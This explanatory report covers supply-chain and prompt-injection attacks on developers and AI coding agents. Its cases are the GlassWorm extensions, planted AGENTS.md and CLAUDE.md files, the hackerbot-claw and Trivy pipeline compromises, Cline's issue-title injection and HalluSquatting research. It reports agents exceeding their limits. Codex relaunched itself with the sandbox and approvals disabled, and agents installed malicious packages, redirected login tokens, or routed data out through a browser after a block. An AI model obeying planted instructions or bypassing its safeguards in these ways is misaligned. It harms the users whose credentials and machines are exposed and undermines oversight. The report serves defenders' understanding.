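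The two sides also disagreed about the number of victims. iTnews reported more than 10,700 downloads for the first seven extensions, and the reported total later reached 35,800. The foundation believes this overstates the number of affected users, because it includes downloads by bots and downloads the attackers generated to make their extensions look popular. It didn't publish a lower estimate. Neither figure measures how many tokens the attackers obtained.

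The foundation removed the known malicious extensions, revoked or replaced the associated tokens, and declared the incident closed on 21 October. It promised shorter token lifetimes, faster revocation and automated scans before publication. It also worked with Microsoft's security response team to give its tokens a recognisable prefix, which makes leaked ones easier to find in public code.

### The later waves

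GlassWorm returned within weeks. heise online's *Malware Still Active* reported three more infected packages on Open VSX that used the same techniques. In December, John Tuckner of the security company Secure Annex found another 24 extensions, according to Briefly's *GlassWorm Returns with 24 Malicious Extensions Impersonating Popular Developer Tools*. The Hacker News listed Flutter, React, Tailwind, Vim and Vue among the tools they imitated. Attackers don't need a stolen token to publish an imitation, because they can use their own account and wait for developers to install it by mistake.

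In 2026 the attackers began keeping the malicious code out of many of the extensions they published. *72 Malicious Open VSX Extensions Linked to GlassWorm Campaign*, which counts extensions found since 31 January, explains that they exploited extension packs and dependencies. An extension that looked harmless on its own could cause the editor to install another that loaded GlassWorm. SC Media reports that the security company Socket found nearly 100 new malicious extensions in March, along with about 20 "sleepers" that didn't yet contain anything malicious. The counts of 72 and nearly 100 probably overlap.

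Socket found 73 more extensions in April, most of them still dormant. Six had started fetching malware in the week of the discovery, and eight more did so the week after. A scan at publication would have found little in an extension that was still dormant.

This is the latest wave with a clear date. ThreatCluster's *GlassWorm Malware Resurfaces in Open VSX Extensions Following Token Leak* summarises another Socket finding, that extensions disguised as colour themes could download further malware. The summary is undated, so it may describe a later wave or an earlier one.

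Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* says that the registry had relied mainly on investigating extensions after someone reported them. That is part of the reason it was an easier target than Microsoft's marketplace, which scans every new version with several antivirus engines and runs extensions in an isolated machine to watch what they do. If Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, VS Code uninstalls it from users' computers. These stricter checks did not keep GlassWorm out entirely.

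In June 2026 Microsoft also added a two-hour delay before VS Code automatically updates extensions, according to CipherWatch's *VS Code Adds Two-Hour Extension Auto-Update Delay* (2026). The delay would have done little against the first wave of GlassWorm, because Koi's warning came the day after the malicious releases. It also doesn't apply to first installations, so it doesn't protect against imitation extensions.

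A longer delay would help more, and VS Code 1.125, released on 17 June, added a setting for this. jsimecek pointed this out in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a post on the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code. The reply was that Cursor already lets a team's administrators delay both updates and new installations. Such delays also hold back security fixes, and they cannot stop an extension that is already installed from downloading malware itself.

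### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

An instruction file is a text file that a coding agent loads and treats as guidance. A typical one explains how to run a project's tests and which tools to use. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a file named AGENTS.md, as do Cursor and others. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Agents are supposed to follow these files, so an attacker who can plant one doesn't have to get the agent to mistake data for an instruction.

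Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how a coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install an npm package known to be malicious. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the request to an AGENTS.md file, written in the simple text format Markdown, in the Downloads folder where the agent was running.

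The file was 13 KB long and looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the request to install the package near the end. Its length and dull tone seem deliberate. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a short request to install the package is refused.

Nobody knows how the file reached the computer, so the attacker's dwell time is unclear. Weizman and Samet showed that a website could have put it there, because a web page can save a file to Downloads under any name without a click. When the news site BleepingComputer tried their demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and only showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval first (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). There is no evidence that this attacker used this method.

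The user also has to start an agent in that folder. Forever found that this happens at about half of its customers, but those customers are companies, and one employee seems to be enough for a company to count. VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Forever saw more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions start in Downloads. Without the total number of sessions, that count shows only that the habit isn't rare.

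### The tests on Codex and Claude Code

Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an instruction file only in a trusted folder, and Markovic explains that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Given any task in that folder, Codex first added a new MCP server to its settings. The command to start this server installed the attacker's package.

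Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, the researchers had replaced the package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package only once. All the figures come from Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen notes that nobody has checked them independently.

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which blocked the download. Codex got around this by starting a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off. David writes that the attacker's file contained an instruction to do this, but Cornelißen quotes Forever's description of the option that turned them off as "a flag the model wrote itself". A company could search its instruction files for the option if the attacker's file contained it, but only a block on using the option would help if the model generated it.

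The harm the real package would have done is also uncertain. According to David, the file started the installation through a macOS system program, whereas the malware campaign behind the package targets Windows. The attacker may have combined incompatible parts. Even so, Forever advises treating any computer with the package installed as compromised.

For Claude Code, Weizman and Samet wrote a CLAUDE.md file. They found Claude much harder to fool, so they had to use a different approach. In the file, they asked for a small change to the project's settings and presented the new value as the address of the company's internal gateway. After the change, Claude Code sent its requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's, and each request included the user's OAuth token. The researchers could then use the token without the agent. They replayed it against Anthropic's real service, which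 treated them as the user.

Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. In the next session, the researchers' server could respond in place of the model and send commands for Claude Code to run. The researchers also ran code within the same session in about a fifth of the attempts.

It is hard to estimate users' risk from the 50% figure. Markovic points out that Claude Code normally prompts a person to approve this kind of change and often refuses suspicious ones. A user who reads those prompts carefully should face a lower risk than one who has turned approvals off.

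### Is there really nothing to patch?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab. Both companies already advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Weizman and Samet wrote that there was nothing for either company to patch, because an agent that follows an AGENTS.md file is working as designed. They compared such an agent to a browser that displays a phishing page.

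This excuses the companies too easily. Browsers on Windows and macOS mark downloaded files as coming from the internet, and an agent could check for that mark before following an instruction file. It could also refuse to let any file change where it sends its own login token. Browser makers added warnings about phishing pages even though their browsers displayed those pages correctly.

Anthropic has made similar changes before. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had released three patches in six months against malicious configuration files. Claude Code also asks users whether they trust a folder that contains configuration files.

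But the same article describes an attack that avoids this warning by using a README, the text file that introduces almost every software project. The agent reads the README, concludes that a script mentioned there is part of its task, and runs it. Checking instruction files more strictly would not prevent this.

Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes a larger test, in which researchers inserted malicious instructions into 500 README files. Agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often followed the instructions, and their position in the file made little difference. Direct commands worked best, which is hard to reconcile with Forever's view that the attack on Codex depended on its calm, routine tone. However, the two tests used instructions for different actions, so both results could be right.

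### Surviving in a text file

Instruction files also help attackers who have already got in. The agent reloads the file in each new session, so one successful attack can keep affecting the agent's work. Security researchers call this persistence.

NVIDIA demonstrated the attack with a malicious software package that wrote an AGENTS.md file for Codex to read. NVIDIA acknowledged that the attacker must already be able to run code, and OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk. OpenAI's assessment seems right about the initial damage, but the file makes recovery harder because it can remain in the project after someone removes the package.

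Hostile text can also get an agent to edit an agent's instruction file. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) tests agents with malicious requests hidden in bug reports and similar issues. Some of its attacks tell the agent to weaken the rules in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and others plant scripts that run again later. The headline success rate was 79% across 4,176 runs with six combinations of agent and model. If a developer shares an altered instruction file with the rest of the project, colleagues' agents will load it too. Backslash Security, which sells security tools for developers, warns that teams check their build files for this sort of tampering but not AGENTS.md.

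The Codex attack spread from the instruction file to Codex's settings. These apply to the whole computer, so every later session would start the attacker's MCP server, whichever project the user opened. Deleting AGENTS.md would not undo this. VPNLab advises users to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar MCP servers and API addresses, remove them by hand and replace their tokens.

### Scanning code and scanning text

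Before anyone installs an extension, a registry can scan its code for known malware or invisible characters and run it in isolation to see which files and network addresses it uses. GlassWorm's later waves avoided much of this screening by fetching the malicious code afterwards. But the extension still has to download and run that code, which gives defenders another chance to detect it.

Plain text is harder to judge. "Install these packages before you start" is a normal line in a legitimate AGENTS.md file, and blocking every such line would make the files much less useful. Its effect depends on the package, the model, the agent's settings and the folder where the user starts the agent. A scanner could have caught the file on the customer's computer by comparing the package name with a list of known malware, but it would have missed a new package. Forever detected the agent's attempt to install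 a package already on such a list, not the text itself.

GlassWorm is also easier for defenders to undo than a malicious instruction file. The Eclipse Foundation could withdraw GlassWorm's extensions and revoke the publishing tokens for everyone at once, but nobody can recall an instruction file from thousands of Downloads folders, so each user or company has to find it.

GlassWorm has been a much larger threat so far. Researchers have linked roughly 200 malicious or dormant extensions to it, while the instruction file was planted on one computer and Forever stopped it in time. An automatic update also reaches victims without any action on their part, whereas the instruction file works only if someone starts an agent in the right folder and the model complies. Attackers can also combine the two methods. A malicious version of the Trivy extension, part of the campaign against build pipelines,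 contained written instructions for coding agents on the developer's computer.

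## Build pipelines: the hackerbot-claw campaign

The attackers could publish the malicious Trivy extension under the real project's name because they had already broken into the project's build pipeline. Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities, suffered the most damage in a series of attacks on open-source projects in February and March 2026. The series is known as hackerbot-claw, after the GitHub account behind most of the attacks.

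### Why a pipeline handles text from strangers

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project on GitHub by copying the project, editing the copy and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edit. Maintainers can't test every request by hand, so they write workflows that run on GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions. A workflow can start when someone opens a pull request, reports an issue or posts a comment.

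The same service often publishes the finished software. To do so, it needs credentials such as an npm token or a key to the company's cloud account, which the project stores on GitHub as secrets. GitHub also gives each job a temporary token for the project, which may let the job change the code.

GitHub normally gives a workflow started by an outsider's pull request no secrets and read-only access to the code. Some chores, such as labelling requests or correcting a contributor's formatting, need more access, so GitHub also offers the pull_request_target trigger, which runs the workflow with the project's own permissions. This is reasonably safe if the workflow never runs anything from the request. Datadog Security Labs recommends avoiding the trigger where possible, and otherwise running the workflow only after a maintainer has reviewed the request and added a label.

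Some projects use the trigger but run the stranger's version of the code anyway, in a place where it can access the project's secrets. Others insert text the stranger wrote, such as the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code), into a command. The computer may then execute part of that text, much as a database does in an SQL injection. Either mistake makes the pipeline a confused deputy, because a person with no rights in the project can use the pipeline's rights.

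### tj-actions, a year earlier

Attackers were stealing pipeline secrets before AI agents were involved. A workflow can include ready-made steps called actions, which other people maintain. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories relied on it, according to Ruiz's *Wake-up call for GitHub Actions!*.

On 14 March 2025, an attacker altered the action to write each pipeline's secrets into the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets.

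The projects didn't have to install an update to be affected. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, a label that the action's owner can move to different code. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* records that the attacker moved the tags for versions 1 to 45.0.7 to a single malicious commit (a saved change to the code). StepSecurity, a company that monitors pipelines, noticed the attack the same day because an unexpected address appeared in a workflow's network traffic, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*.

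Researchers were also warning about workflows that run strangers' code. In September 2025, Orca Security reported that it had exploited GitHub Actions flaws across thousands of repositories, including projects maintained by Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA.

### Seven projects in ten days

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) is StepSecurity's report on the campaign. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, the hackerbot-claw account searched public repositories for vulnerable workflows and attacked at least seven projects. In most of the attacks, it tried to make the pipeline download and run the same script.

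| Project | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | The workflow ran a contributor's code with the project's permissions | The attacker's code ran and stole a token |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Any user could start a workflow by posting a comment, and it ran the contributor's script | The attacker's code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The workflow put a branch name into a command | The attacker's code probably ran |
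| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The workflow put file names into a command | The attacker's code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | The workflow put a branch name into a command | Part of the command ran, but an encoding error stopped the rest |
| ambient-code/platform | An AI reviewer loaded a contributor's instruction file | The reviewer refused |
| Trivy | The workflow ran a contributor's code with the project's permissions | The attacker took over the repository |

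Sharma's article says in different places that the attacker ran code in at least four, in five, and in at least six of the seven projects. Its evidence confirms code execution in awesome-go, Akri and Trivy. For the Microsoft and Datadog projects, Sharma infers this mainly from unexplained pauses of about two and a half minutes in the build logs.

The attacker needed six attempts over 18 hours to get the awesome-go token, which allowed changes to one of the most popular repositories on GitHub. But GitHub cancels this kind of token when the job ends, and Sharma doesn't report any changes made with it. Datadog's maintainers fixed their workflows within nine hours, partly by allowing only project members to start them. GitHub later banned the attacker's account.

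It is less certain that an AI agent ran the campaign by itself. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma accepts that it was autonomous, and so does Robinson (2026) in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an Open Source Security Foundation advisory. Datadog writes only that the attacker "claimed to be an AI agent". grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* mentions an analysis in which Pillar Security, another security company, found signs that a person may have been guiding the bot.

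An agent may well have made the search easier and the retries quicker. Datadog considers current models particularly efficient at exploiting well-documented flaws when they can see the results of each attempt. But an ordinary scanner could find these flaws too. The security company BoostSecurity reports in *MegaGame10418* that it had identified the one in Trivy's workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack.

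### The AI reviewer that refused

The attack on ambient-code/platform targeted Claude Code, the AI agent that the project used to review pull requests. The review workflow loaded the agent's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from the contributor's version of the project. The attacker replaced this file with instructions for Claude to alter the project's README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. In a second pull request, the attacker presented similar instructions as the project's review policy.

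Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and posted warnings for the maintainers. GitHub's job summary preserved its reasoning on the second request. Claude had loaded the attacker's file as trusted project guidance, but the list of changes under review then showed that the pull request had introduced the instructions and deleted the project's real documentation. Claude concluded that the file was an attempted prompt injection and wrote an honest review instead. The review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

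The workflow limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests and issues, so it could not have changed the README or committed anything even if it had tried to follow the file. It could still have posted the false approval, and only its refusal prevented that. Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held in the whole campaign, which understates the role of the command limits.

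The workflow was otherwise badly configured, since any GitHub user could start it and it had permission to change the code. Sharma notes that Anthropic's documentation warns against letting anyone start such a workflow and that its examples give Claude read-only access.

### The issue sorter at Cline

Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, gave a similar agent much more freedom. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue, wrote a first response, and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow put the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt.

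The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection*. He tested it on a copy of the project, using a title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper tool before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the tool in every attempt, and the tool's installation script could then run any code Khan chose.

This result is very different from the one at ambient-code, but it doesn't show that one model is safe and the other isn't. The reviewer's task included examining a suspicious change, and the attacker wanted it to do things no reviewer should do. Khan's request looked like a routine troubleshooting step, and Claude had no reason to inspect the tool's contents first.

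The issue workflow could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't publish anything. However, it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. GitHub uses this cache to keep files from one job and speed up later ones. Code running in the issue workflow could replace the saved files, and the nightly workflow would then load the altered files while it had the publishing tokens.

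Those tokens could publish Cline's main releases as well as the test versions, though the maintainers might have assumed the tokens were limited to test versions. Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace tie each token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, but got no response. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of Khan publishing the details on 9 February. By then, someone else had probably used the flaw. Khan had noticed failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of a cache-tampering tool. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer claimed to have working Cline credentials.

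Cline told Khan the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens. But it had deleted the wrong npm token, as Cline's *Post-mortem* explains, and the npm page it checked showed no active tokens. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. This version was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

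The altered version was available for about eight hours, although grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it after about 14 minutes. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

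grith's headline goes further than the evidence. It counts every download as a compromised machine, and nobody has shown that the thief got in through an issue title. Khan calls this the most obvious path, which seems right, since it was open at the time and led to exactly the token that the thief used.

Cline considers the harm to users low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have used the same token to send them malware. Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also no longer keeps a long-lived npm token that an attacker could steal.

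### From a Trivy token to developers' AI assistants

Trivy's token appears to have been stolen before 28 February, when hackerbot-claw opened the pull request to which Sharma attributes the theft. The technology blogger Stéphane Robert reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer took from the project's audit logs. At 00:18 UTC on 27 February, a different account opened a pull request and closed it almost immediately. By 12:01 that day, someone was using the stolen token, 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request.

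BoostSecurity recovered the code from the earlier request. The code searched the pipeline's memory for secrets and sent them to an outside address, which received its last message nine minutes after the attacker submitted the code. The maintainer believes both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) adds that someone used Trivy's service account to create branches with the same unusual emoji name as hackerbot-claw's. The bot's operator may therefore have carried out the campaign's most damaging theft using a known technique, and there is no clear evidence that the AI agent did it.

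This token was more damaging to lose than the one from awesome-go because it was a long-lived personal access token for the service account, used by at least 33 workflows across Aqua's projects. The attacker made the Trivy repository private, put an empty one in its place and deleted years of releases.

They also published versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 of Trivy's VS Code extension on Open VSX, the registry that GlassWorm had used. Van der Zee and Burckhardt found in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX* that both versions contained code missing from the project's public repository. The code looked for AI coding assistants on the developer's computer and started them with a prompt and very broad permissions. grith names five assistants that the code tried to start with their permission checks turned off.

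The first version told the assistant to search for credentials and other private data and send them out by email or messaging, according to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*. The second was narrower and told it to write system information and tokens into a report and upload it to a new repository through the developer's own GitHub login. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) also describes the behaviour as refined between versions. The attacker may have found that the first prompt was too vague or that assistants refused it.

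An extension can already read a developer's files, so the attacker didn't need AI to steal the tokens. Using an assistant let the attacker put English instructions in the extension instead of the malicious code a scanner would look for. HEAL Security also notes the absence of conventional malware. An assistant can also look for secrets in places the attacker didn't think to list. But the method fails on a computer with no assistant, and a model may refuse the instructions. It also leaves traces, such as an assistant the developer didn't start or an unfamiliar repository in the developer's account.

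VPN Central reports that Open VSX removed the versions on 28 February, so they were available for at most two days. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 but lists only version 1.8.12. INCIBE advises anyone who used that version to remove it and replace their secrets.

### The second attack on Trivy

At 03:47 UTC on 28 February, about 27 hours after the token theft, the attacker edited Trivy's README to boast about the first compromise. Proulx infers from a series of failed jobs that Aqua replaced the token at around 06:08. The mass deletion of releases came 18 hours later, at 00:14 on 1 March. If both times are right, the attacker had another way in by then.

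Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the company replaced credentials on 1 March but missed some that still worked. It doesn't identify them. Proulx first reported that Aqua had never replaced the service account's token, then corrected this and left open how the attacker regained access.

On 19 March, the attacker used the service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also used the tj-actions method on trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside other projects' pipelines, moving 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious code. More than 10,000 workflows referred to trivy-action. The malicious code stole credentials and then let the real scan run, so the pipelines appeared to work normally.

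*From Scanner to Stealer* describes how CrowdStrike's engineers traced a sudden rise in alerts about scripts on several customers' systems to trivy-action. BoostSecurity's monitoring flagged the service account for deleting tags and publishing releases unusually fast. Aqua says that it identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, within three hours, but according to its own list of exposure periods, the malicious trivy-action remained available until 05:40 the next morning.

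The attacker also interfered with the response by deleting the online discussion about the February incident. In the replacement discussion, 47 accounts posted meaningless praise within 12 seconds. On 22 March the attacker published two more malicious Trivy images. The maintainers later reset all their credentials. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, a statement by itaysk, they apologised for failing to protect the project's supply chain and respond effectively.

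The March malware contained a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua accepts that the label could be false but finds it plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. It is unclear whether TeamPCP also ran hackerbot-claw. Aqua describes the two attacks as stages of one operation, which fits the surviving credentials, but whoever stole those credentials could have sold or shared them.

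### Which later thefts began with Trivy?

The best-supported link is to the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has "high confidence" that an attacker got into the Commission's Amazon cloud account through Trivy. The Commission was running a compromised version, the attacker was looking for Amazon credentials, and the first access came on 19 March, the day of the Trivy attack. The attacker used the stolen key to create another one, presumably to be harder to notice.

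The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the intrusion began. The alerts concerned misuse of Amazon's programming interfaces, a possible account compromise and unusually heavy traffic. The team secured the stolen key on 25 March and disabled the new ones. The attacker had taken about 91.7 GB of compressed data, relating to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service. On 28 March the data appeared on the website of ShinyHunters, a different criminal group.

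The *Supply Chain Security Incident Update* (2026) from Checkmarx, another security company, calls Trivy the "likely vector" for the theft of Checkmarx's own credentials. On 23 March, attackers redirected 35 tags of the GitHub action for KICS, a Checkmarx scanner, to malicious code. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that the tags pointed to that code for about four hours, until shortly after a user alerted the maintainers.

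The link to LiteLLM, which gives developers a common way to call different AI models, is less certain. The company's *Security Update* says that the incident "may be linked" to Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* says that the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, which were available for about 40 minutes before the Python package registry quarantined them.

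Microsoft (2026) treats the Checkmarx and LiteLLM attacks as an expansion of the same campaign, and in April it added the command-line program of the password manager Bitwarden. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites Mandiant's estimate of more than 1,000 affected environments. That figure covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how many organisations lost credentials through Trivy.

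The attack on Bitwarden goes back to the Trivy compromise through two other companies' pipelines, if Checkmarx is right about how its own credentials leaked. Robert explains that Bitwarden's repository used a Checkmarx action that attackers had compromised. According to Checkmarx's timeline (2026), attackers were still publishing malicious versions of its software on 22 April, using credentials that had remained in a cache. Bitwarden says that nobody accessed its users' stored passwords.

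## Experiments in taking over many agents at once

In the Trivy attacks, a few altered pieces of software exposed the secrets of many organisations. Most of the attacks on AI agents described so far were smaller, with an attacker planting a false bug report or an instruction file and waiting for an agent to read it. Researchers have tested two ways to hijack many agents. An attacker could put hostile content where many agents will fetch it by mistake, or write a prompt that each hijacked agent passes on to other agents.

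### Projects that models misname

People often ask a coding agent to download a GitHub project by name, without giving the account that owns it. GitHub needs the account name too, which few users remember, so the agent has to supply it. If the agent doesn't look it up, its language model generates one from memory, and sometimes that account doesn't exist. An attacker who knows which nonexistent account a model tends to produce can register it and publish a project there under the expected name. The agent then downloads the attacker's files and may follow instructions in them.

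Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, named this attack HalluSquatting, after hallucination, in which a model invents something, and typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a common misspelling of a web address. They classified it as promptware, meaning a prompt built to make an AI application behave like malware. Most earlier promptware needed a way to reach a chosen victim, such as an email or a calendar invitation. With HalluSquatting, the attacker contacts nobody, and the victims' own agents fetch the hostile content.

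The researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of 15 projects, 100 times per model and project. For five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time. For ten projects created in 2025 that were popular at the time of the study, they were wrong 92.4% of the time, probably because the older projects were in their training data and the newer ones weren't. The risk is therefore greatest when a project has just become popular and many people want to download it.

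The 92.4% figure overstates what an attacker could use, because many of the wrong guesses pointed to an account that somebody already owned or were placeholders such as "username". The models made up an account that was free to register in 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, and the rate for individual projects ranged from 2.8% to 58%.

The wrong guesses were also repetitive, which helps an attacker. In 12 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model gave the same guess at least 90% of the time. An attacker could predict some of the invented accounts from the project's name alone, without querying a model. GitHub could predict and reserve them just as easily.

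### Searching before fetching

Coding agents can usually search the web, which makes them much more likely to name the right project. In one set of tests by Spira and colleagues, Cursor's command-line agent named the right project in 877 of 939 runs (93.4%) when it searched before downloading. When it didn't, it named the wrong project in 438 of 442 runs (99.1%).

The models chose when to search, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But searching is the most likely explanation for such a large gap, since a model that has never encountered a project can only guess who owns it. In a wider test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right every time it searched and wrong every time it didn't.

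Whether an agent searches depends on the model, the application and the wording of the request. In Cursor's command-line agent, four models from Google and OpenAI searched in 59% to 99% of runs and named the wrong project in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable runs. Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs, and its average error rate was 71.5%. Google's Gemini CLI searched even less often, and in 26% of its runs it tried to download from an account that an attacker could have registered.

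Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when the researchers asked it to clone (download) a project, but in only 2% when they asked it to print a command for doing so. Sonnet 4.5 searched more often with the second wording, so users can't rely on a safe phrasing. They can protect themselves by giving the project's full address so that the model doesn't have to guess it.

A search isn't a complete defence either. One project in the tests had a name similar to other projects' names, and all three models tested on it still chose wrongly in about half of the runs with one of the most reliable wordings.

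### How often the whole attack worked

For the full attack, Spira and colleagues chose LibrePods, a popular project that makes Apple's AirPods work better with other companies' devices. They registered the account name that models most often invented for it and filled the account with a harmless copy of the project. They then asked six coding assistants to download LibrePods, with 20 trials for each configuration. For the second stage, they added hostile instructions to the downloaded files on their own test machine. Some instructions led the agent to run a script that collected fake access keys, and others told it to use its own tools to send out a summary of the conversation.

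| Coding assistant (model) | Goal of the instructions | Downloaded the false project | Then carried out the instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor (GPT-5.2 Codex) | Misuse a tool | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Cursor command-line agent (Grok Code) | Run a script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5) | Run a script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
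| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5) | Misuse a tool | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
| Windsurf (SWE-1.5) | Run a script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat (GPT-4.1) | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline (KAT-Coder-Pro V1) | Run a script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |

The overall rate is the product of the two stages. For Cursor with Sonnet 4.5, it is

$$\frac{7}{20} \times \frac{5}{7} = \frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

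In 13 of the 20 trials, Cursor did not download the false project. In two others, it downloaded the project but did not run the script. Windsurf downloaded the false project every time, so a search would probably help it most. If searching cut its wrong downloads to the 6.6% seen in Cursor's command-line agent and nothing else changed, its overall rate would fall from 65% to about 4%.

These rates are rough, since a result of 25% in 20 trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. LibrePods was also an unusually good target. On average across the models, more than half of the guesses for LibrePods named the account the researchers registered, while no single guess made up more than 35% of the guesses for any of the ten recent projects. An attacker who chose one of those projects would probably catch fewer agents.

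The hostile instructions were not especially sophisticated. Some openly addressed AI agents and ordered them to stop and run a command, but no assistant refused because of what the instructions said. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the hostile files only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run the project. Most people who download a project would eventually ask something like that.

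### Personal assistants and skills

Spira and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed, and two related personal assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. Users can extend these assistants with skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, offers more than 56,000 skills.

An assistant can get a skill's name wrong even when the user types it correctly. It may drop a word it takes for filler, or the marketplace may display one name and file the skill under another. OpenClaw, running Sonnet 4.6, chose a name that nobody had registered in 127 of 140 attempts to install 14 skills. The researchers picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't apply to skills in general. But one was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations. In 40 attempts to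 install it, across four models, OpenClaw never installed the right skill, and it chose the same unregistered name 38 times.

Searching is a weaker protection on ClawHub than on GitHub. When an assistant is unsure, it searches ClawHub and installs the top result, so an attacker could try to get a hostile skill ranked above the real one. For three skills with Chinese documentation, the real skill was not among the first ten results for a request in English.

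The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of personal assistant and model. They measured installation with harmless copies and then tested hostile code in a skill on their own machine, so each overall rate is again the product of the rates for two stages. An attack that handed over control of the computer's terminal succeeded in 40% to 100% of cases. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex had the lowest rate. That model was the only one that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. Several combinations had ten successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%.

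ZeroClaw blocks the usual command for sending data to an outside server. When a hostile skill told it to send out the conversation, the agent sent it through the user's web browser instead.

### Recruitment without a botnet

Spira and colleagues measured recruitment, meaning how often an agent fetches the wrong resource and then follows the instructions in it. They took over only their own test machines and did not connect a group of hijacked agents to a common controller, so they did not build a botnet, despite the paper's title. The experiments did not test whether an attacker could keep thousands of such agents under control for weeks.

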